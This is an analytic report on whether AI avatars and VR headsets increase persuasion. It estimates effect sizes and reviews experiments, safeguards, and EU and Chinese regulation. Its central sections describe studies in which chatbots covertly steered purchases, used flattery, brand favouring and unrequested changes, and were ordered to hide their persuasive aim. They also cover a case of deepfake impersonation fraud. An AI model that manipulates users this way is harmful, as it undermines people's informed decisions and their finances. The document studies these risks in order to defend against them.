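A simple forecast treats presence as the link between the headset and the change of mind. Suppose that immersion correlates at 0.3 with presence, and presence at 0.2 to 0.3 with persuasion. If immersion affects persuasion only through presence, the two correlations multiply:

0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06

0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

When half the people get the headset, a correlation r converts to a standardised effect by

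d = 2r / √(1 − r²),

which gives a d of 0.12 to 0.18. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, the headset adds 3 to 4.5 points.

A standard deviation of 25 points is realistic. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), a study of 60 British policy issues, reported a difference of 6.8 points as a d of 0.25, which implies a standard deviation of about 27.

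The correlations are only illustrative, and using published values instead changes the answer a great deal. Cummings and Bailenson describe the effect of immersion on presence as medium-sized, conventionally a correlation of 0.3. Ma and colleagues found a strong effect, conventionally 0.5. In Lim and colleagues' experiment, the difference in spatial presence between a headset and text chat was larger still (d = 1.7, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.65).

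For the second link, Ladeira, de Oliveira Santini and colleagues (2025), in *Consumer Behaviour in the Metaverse*, pooled research on shopping in virtual and augmented reality, with 39,580 participants in total. Presence correlated at 0.41 with attitudes and at about 0.4 with intentions, such as buying or recommending a product. In their model that included enjoyment and flow (being engrossed in an activity), the direct link from presence to attitudes was only 0.19.

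| Immersion to presence | Presence to persuasion | Product | d | Points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (illustrative) | 0.2 (illustrative) | 0.06 | 0.12 | 3.0 |
| 0.3 (illustrative) | 0.3 (illustrative) | 0.09 | 0.18 | 4.5 |
| 0.3 (convention for "medium") | 0.19 (direct link only) | 0.06 | 0.11 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 (convention for "medium") | 0.41 (full correlation) | 0.12 | 0.25 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 (convention for "strong") | 0.41 (full correlation) | 0.21 | 0.42 | 10.5 |
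| 0.65 (headset against text chat) | 0.41 (full correlation) | 0.27 | 0.55 | 13.8 |

The bottom rows are probably too high, because a correlation of 0.41 does not mean that presence causes that much persuasion. If presence makes shopping more fun, and fun improves attitudes, the forecast should use the full 0.41. But if people who are enjoying themselves report more presence, 0.19 is closer to the truth. Ladeira and colleagues assume that presence comes first, but their data can't confirm this. Their model also produces a negative indirect effect through flow, although both links in that path are positive. They suggest a statistical explanation, but the result is a reason not to rely heavily on the 0.19 either.

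Experiments that measured persuasion directly provide a check. Nikolaou's pooled estimate for headsets against less immersive media, g = 0.21, comes to about 5 points. A d of 0.21 is equivalent to a correlation of 0.104, so we can work backwards to find how strong the second link must be:

0.104 / 0.5 ≈ 0.21 if immersion has a strong effect on presence

0.104 / 0.3 ≈ 0.35 if it has a medium one.

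The illustrative range of 0.2 to 0.3 was therefore a fair guess, and 5 points is a more believable forecast than 10 or 14.

### Why an avatar may not fit the forecast

The forecast applies to avatars seen in a headset. It is based on spatial presence, the feeling of being in another place, so it predicts almost no advantage over text chat for an avatar on a laptop, which doesn't put the user in a virtual setting. But in the shopping experiment by Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, the avatar of an unnamed woman outperformed the chatbot by about d = 0.4, or 10 points on the forecast's scale.

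The avatar's advantage on green attitudes was closer to the headset forecast. The width of its confidence interval implies a d of about 0.17, or 4 points, with a plausible range from −3 to 11 points. Both conversions use the spread of scores left after adjusting for people's earlier answers. That spread is narrower than the raw one, so the conversions make the avatar look somewhat more effective than the forecast would.

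If the shopping result is real, it probably came from something other than the feeling of being in a place. The avatar had a voice, and people may have talked more or felt more pressure to please it. A forecast with only one route to persuasion omits these factors. It also omits distraction and nausea, which could make a headset less persuasive than predicted.

In the shopping research, presence correlated almost as strongly with interactivity (0.46) as with vividness (0.52). A text chat is already interactive, so giving a chatbot a body mainly adds vividness. Studies that compare an interactive virtual world with a passive film change both, so they would overstate what an avatar adds to a chatbot.

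The 0.41 figure also describes attitudes to shops and products. It may not apply to a road charge, which users can't try on or take home. Results varied widely even within shopping. About 92% of the variation in the correlations between presence and intentions reflected real differences between studies rather than chance.

### When a few points become harm

Suppose a headset adds 5 points, or d = 0.2. If opinions follow a bell curve and 50% of users would sign a petition after a text chat, about 58% would sign after the same conversation in a headset.

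Far fewer people usually accept harmful offers to begin with. If 2% of people would put their savings into a worthless investment after a text chat, the same shift would raise the figure to about 3.2% with a headset. That would mean about 12 more victims per 1,000 users, a 60% increase. A small average effect can therefore matter a lot when the decision is rare and costly.

Most of the risk would still come from the conversation. Text chat has moved political opinions by around ten points in large trials, so a dishonest campaign would gain more by replacing leaflets with a chatbot than by giving the chatbot an avatar.

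The gain for weak arguments may also be larger than the average, as it was in Breves's experiment on presence. An experiment in which an AI gives accurate advice about packaging can't show how large that gain would be.

Decisions made on the spot are riskier because persuasion has no time to fade. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) reports that a text chatbot steered people towards one of two books. The steering worked even on participants who correctly guessed which book the chatbot was promoting (p < 0.001). It may have worked better on those who did not notice, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). An avatar that can take payment during the conversation could profit from an effect that would have mostly disappeared a month later.

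Some users are probably easier to influence than others, but researchers know little about who they are. In the shopping research, the link between presence and attitudes was stronger in older samples, by about 0.1 for each ten years of average age. Ladeira and colleagues think this reflects adults in early middle age who grew up with digital technology, rather than the elderly.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow a text chatbot's manipulative recommendations (r = 0.22). People who were better at recognising misinformation flagged more of the manipulative replies (r = 0.19), but followed the recommendations about as often as everyone else (r = −0.07). These correlations are imprecise, with only 150 participants, but they give little support to the idea that being good at recognising misinformation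 protects users from manipulation.

Repeated contact could also increase the effect of the avatar's body. If 40% of each gain lasted until the next monthly conversation, as in the earlier companion example, the 5 points a headset adds per conversation would build up to about 8.

### Cost and reach

Giving an AI a voice is already cheap. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn recorded 722 conversations with their avatars and chatbot, which lasted 5.8 minutes on average. The voice company ElevenLabs lists a price of $0.08 a minute, so voicing an average conversation would cost about 46 cents, not counting the language model. If one conversation in 20 changed someone's decision, the voice would cost about $9 for each person persuaded.

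Getting people to talk to a chatbot is harder than persuading them once they do. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that Zhongren Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of persuading a voter at $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods. Traditional methods could still reach more people, because few voters choose to discuss politics with a chatbot.

If a friendly face doubled the number of people who agreed to talk, it would double the number persuaded, even if each conversation were no more persuasive. However, a face can also persuade without AI. In one experiment that Hedrih describes, with 5,150 people, a three-minute video of a teacher explaining a personal reason for supporting an immigration policy worked as well as a chat with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The two were still about equally effective five weeks later.

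Headsets reach far fewer people than screens do. About 25 million were in use worldwide in 2025. Ladeira and colleagues quote a projection of 2.6 billion metaverse users by 2030, but they count Fortnite and Roblox as part of the metaverse, and people can play both on ordinary screens.

The difference in reach can easily outweigh a difference in persuasive power. In the invented example below, a headset adds d = 0.2 and a talking face on a screen adds d = 0.1. One user in 100 has the conversation, and half of them would have agreed to the proposal anyway.

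| | Headset | Phone or laptop |
|---|---|---|
| People with the device | 25 million | 1 billion |
| People who have the conversation | 250,000 | 10 million |
| Extra people who agree, per 100 | 8 | 4 |
| Extra people who agree in total | 20,000 | 400,000 |

The screen avatar persuades 20 times as many extra people as the headset avatar, despite being half as effective. The total risk from AI avatars over the next few years therefore depends much more on how persuasive a face and voice are on a phone, which is uncertain, than on how persuasive they are in a headset.

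### Fraud with a borrowed face

None of these forecasts applies to fraud in which a criminal uses a synthetic face to impersonate a real person. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of senior colleagues. The employee did not need a persuasive case for the payment, because an instruction from the finance director is normally reason enough to pay.

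Impersonation works by giving the victim a false belief about who is speaking, and obeying may be sensible given that belief. A study that compares an avatar with text chat keeps the speaker's identity constant, so it doesn't measure how often impersonation succeeds. Better faces and voices could make such fraud much more common even if they didn't make an AI more persuasive to people who knew it was an AI.

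Participants in the shopping experiment knew that the Greta Thunberg and Emma Watson avatars were simulations that neither woman had endorsed. The four avatars did not differ significantly in their effect on choices (p = 0.50), so a famous face added no clear benefit when people knew the celebrity was not involved. An unlabelled copy of Watson might influence choices much more, because viewers would think that she was recommending the product herself.

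The remedies also differ, because a law that requires AI to identify itself won't stop a criminal who is already breaking the law. Checks that don't depend on the face are more useful, such as calling the finance director back on a known number or requiring two people to approve a large payment.

### Do people resist better when they know it is AI?

Telling people they are talking to an AI has had almost no effect on how much its text persuades them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 UK adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. One group saw no label. Another saw a prominent AI label before the chat and a banner throughout it. A third saw the same label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method and an order to hide its persuasive purpose.

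| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (0–100) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label, purpose and instructions | 6.3 |

The experiment was large enough to rule out the plain label having an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. People noticed the label (97.8% remembered it afterwards) but learned nothing new from it, because even without a label, at least 98% of participants knew they had been talking to an AI.

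Earlier research supports the same conclusion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy that was labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human expert, or unlabeled. Of those who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how much people changed their minds. In the immigration experiment that Hedrih describes, a chatbot that posed as a human was no more persuasive than one that identified itself as AI.

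Labeling an avatar as AI might matter more than labeling a text chatbot, because a photorealistic face could fool people whom a chat window would not. The experiments on AI doubles and dental advice suggest this but are inconclusive.

Disclosing the purpose cut persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the plain label, more than the 5 points that a headset might add. The estimated effect went in the same direction for all 60 issues. People who saw the instructions argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They did not protect themselves by leaving early, since they wrote slightly more messages than the group without a label.

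These are good results for a short notice, but they have important limits. The notice combined several facts, so nobody knows whether disclosing the purpose alone would be enough or whether most of the effect came from disclosing the order to conceal it. Many people would be suspicious of a chatbot told to hide its aim, but an honest campaign would have no such order to disclose. The notice would also lose its value if companies described their purpose vaguely or falsely, and its effect may wear off once people see it every day.

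Reducing persuasion is not always beneficial. The notice made people resist a chatbot that argued with facts and evidence, so they may have rejected some true claims. On a public-health avatar, the same notice could make people less likely to follow good advice.

### Warnings, sensing and text

Warnings during a conversation can also help. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues built a program that reads a text conversation and uses an animated dog to warn the user when the AI's reply looks manipulative. They had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that used five manipulative tactics, including flattery, favouring a brand and slipping in changes the user had not asked for.

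Without warnings, people followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. With a simple warning at the time, they followed 53.7% (p = 0.004 after correction for multiple comparisons). When they had to write a response to each warning, they followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the other two rates. Explaining the tactics before the conversation did not significantly reduce compliance.

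Each version had only about 30 participants, so the true benefit could be much smaller or larger than 18 points. People given the simple warning still followed more than half of the bad recommendations. They also did not report being more aware of manipulation, which suggests that a warning can make someone hesitate without teaching them to spot the tactic. In every group, the typical participant flagged none of the manipulative replies.

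Adapting the program to avatars would be difficult. A program that reads only the words would miss a sad expression or an avatar standing too close to the user. The user would also have to notice the warning while attending to a voice and a face. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite brain-imaging research in which people were more likely to disregard a warning that interrupted another task, and other work showing that repeated warnings lose their effect. The warning might work better just before a purchase, when the avatar has stopped talking.

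Less evidence supports limits on sensing, because the experiment with heart rate and pupil size could not show that the signals themselves made the chatbot more persuasive. The strongest reason for a limit is that it would sacrifice little, since a headset can work without a heart-rate sensor. People may also want to keep such data private whether or not it makes them easier to persuade.

Offering text chat as an alternative would remove any persuasive force that the avatar's face and voice add for people who switch, but nobody has tested whether offering it reduces manipulation. The people most at risk might prefer the avatar, and those who switched to text would still be talking to a persuasive chatbot. A transcript beside the avatar may be more useful, since people could check its claims without giving up the voice.

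Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn recommend that commercial avatars disclose their sponsor and persuasive aim, ask for consent to personalised persuasion and make it easy to decline, but they did not test these measures. Disclosure of purpose and timely warnings, the two best-supported safeguards, have both worked in text. Disclosure would be straightforward to test next with a talking avatar.

### What European law prohibits

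Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned some kinds of AI manipulation since February 2025. The ban in Article 5(1)(a) applies when an AI system meets three conditions:

1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. It causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

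The last condition leaves a lot of manipulation outside the ban. An avatar that falsely says a road-charge petition closes in ten minutes is deceptive, but one mistaken signature is unlikely to count as significant harm. Losing one's savings to the same trick probably would. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, although the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes enforcement as highly fragmented.

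The ban does not mention avatars or headsets. In the Act's preamble, the European Commission's text of *Recital 29* names virtual reality and brain–machine interfaces as technologies that could facilitate manipulation, because they allow "a higher degree of control of what stimuli are presented to persons". A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not create a separate prohibition, so virtual reality remains legal and a manipulative text chatbot faces the same test as an avatar in a headset.

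The recital's concern is control over what people perceive, which is different from presence, so average effects on persuasion are weak evidence for or against that concern. The experiment in which a virtual stranger steered people across a room is more relevant, although it involved no significant harm.

The recital also covers harm that accumulates over time, so a companion that slowly drains a lonely user's savings could fall under the ban even if no single conversation did much damage. The company need not have intended the harm. The ban can also protect people who notice the technique but can't resist it, which makes sense given that the book-buying chatbot influenced people who had seen through it. But ordinary advertising that complies with other laws does not in itself count as harmful manipulation.

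The Commission published non-binding guidelines on these prohibitions in February 2025. Under the guidelines, subliminal techniques may use sounds, images or touch too brief or subtle for people to notice, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*. A visible smile is not subliminal in this sense, so a case against an ordinary avatar would more likely depend on showing that its behaviour was deceptive or purposefully manipulative.

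The Act's newer disclosure duties, in Article 50, have applied since 2 August 2026. They require providers to make sure that people know when they are interacting with an AI, but not that a chatbot or avatar is trying to persuade them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point to a separate EU regulation on political advertising as a better model, though it does not govern chatbots. It requires advertisements to name their sponsor and explain how they target people.

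### China's rules on human-like AI

China has gone further in regulating AI companions. Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that the country's interim measures on human-like AI took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction, whether through text, images, audio or video.

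Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains providers' main duties. Providers may not encourage emotional dependency or use emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. They must tell users that they are talking to an AI and let users leave promptly when they ask. They may not offer virtual partners or family members to children.

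The ban on emotional manipulation covers some conduct that Article 5 does not, because it doesn't require the harm to be "significant". But the measures exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants and education, unless these involve continuing emotional interaction. A virtual salesperson that talks to each customer once might therefore fall outside them, even though an immediate purchase is one of the clearest ways persuasion can cause harm.

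The anti-addiction rules also target a different problem from the one the experiments studied. Providers must remind users how long they have been talking after every two hours of continuous use, but conversations in the shopping experiment averaged less than six minutes. The reminder may help someone who spends all evening with a companion, but it comes too late to affect a sales pitch that short.

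The penalties are small by European standards. A provider that refuses to correct a violation faces a fine of up to RMB 100,000 (about $15,000), or up to twice that if it endangers people's lives or health. The authorities can also order it to stop the service, which would probably deter a large company more than the fine. Latham & Watkins think the measures probably don't apply to providers based abroad.

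### Should avatars have their own rules?

The best argument for special rules is that a body can influence people in ways that words can't. An avatar can crowd someone, stare at them or choose an expression that suits its purpose, and a headset can control almost everything the user sees and hears. Existing safeguards were mostly built for text. A regulator that examined only the transcript of a conversation might miss manipulation through an avatar's face and movements.

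Supporters of special rules can also argue against waiting for better evidence. In the most relevant experiment, avatars had an advantage of d = 0.4 over text chat, and companies already sell them. If later studies confirm a gain of that size, millions of people may by then be attached to products that would be difficult to change.

But the same experiment found no effect on donations and no clear advantage for the ordinary avatar on attitudes. A strict rule for avatars would also leave out text chatbots, which have shown the largest and best-measured effects on opinion. Companies could avoid the rule by removing the face and keeping the voice, which may be what made the avatars persuasive. A rule about harm or deception would also cover text chatbots and voice systems without a face.

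The case for treating all interfaces alike is stronger for most duties. A user needs to know an AI's sponsor and purpose whether it types or talks, and a false deadline is equally false in either form. Disclosing an AI's purpose has halved persuasion in text chat, where most of the known risk lies, so lawmakers have little reason to require disclosure only for avatars.

A few additional rules for avatars would still make sense, because some forms of influence exist only when an AI has a body or sensors. Companies could be required to record an avatar's expressions, gaze and distance from the user, so that investigators can see what it did as well as what it said. They could also be required to get separate permission to use a person's pulse, pupils or facial movements for persuasion. Both rules would be justified even if avatars were no more persuasive than text on average, since an average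 can't show how one avatar treated one user.
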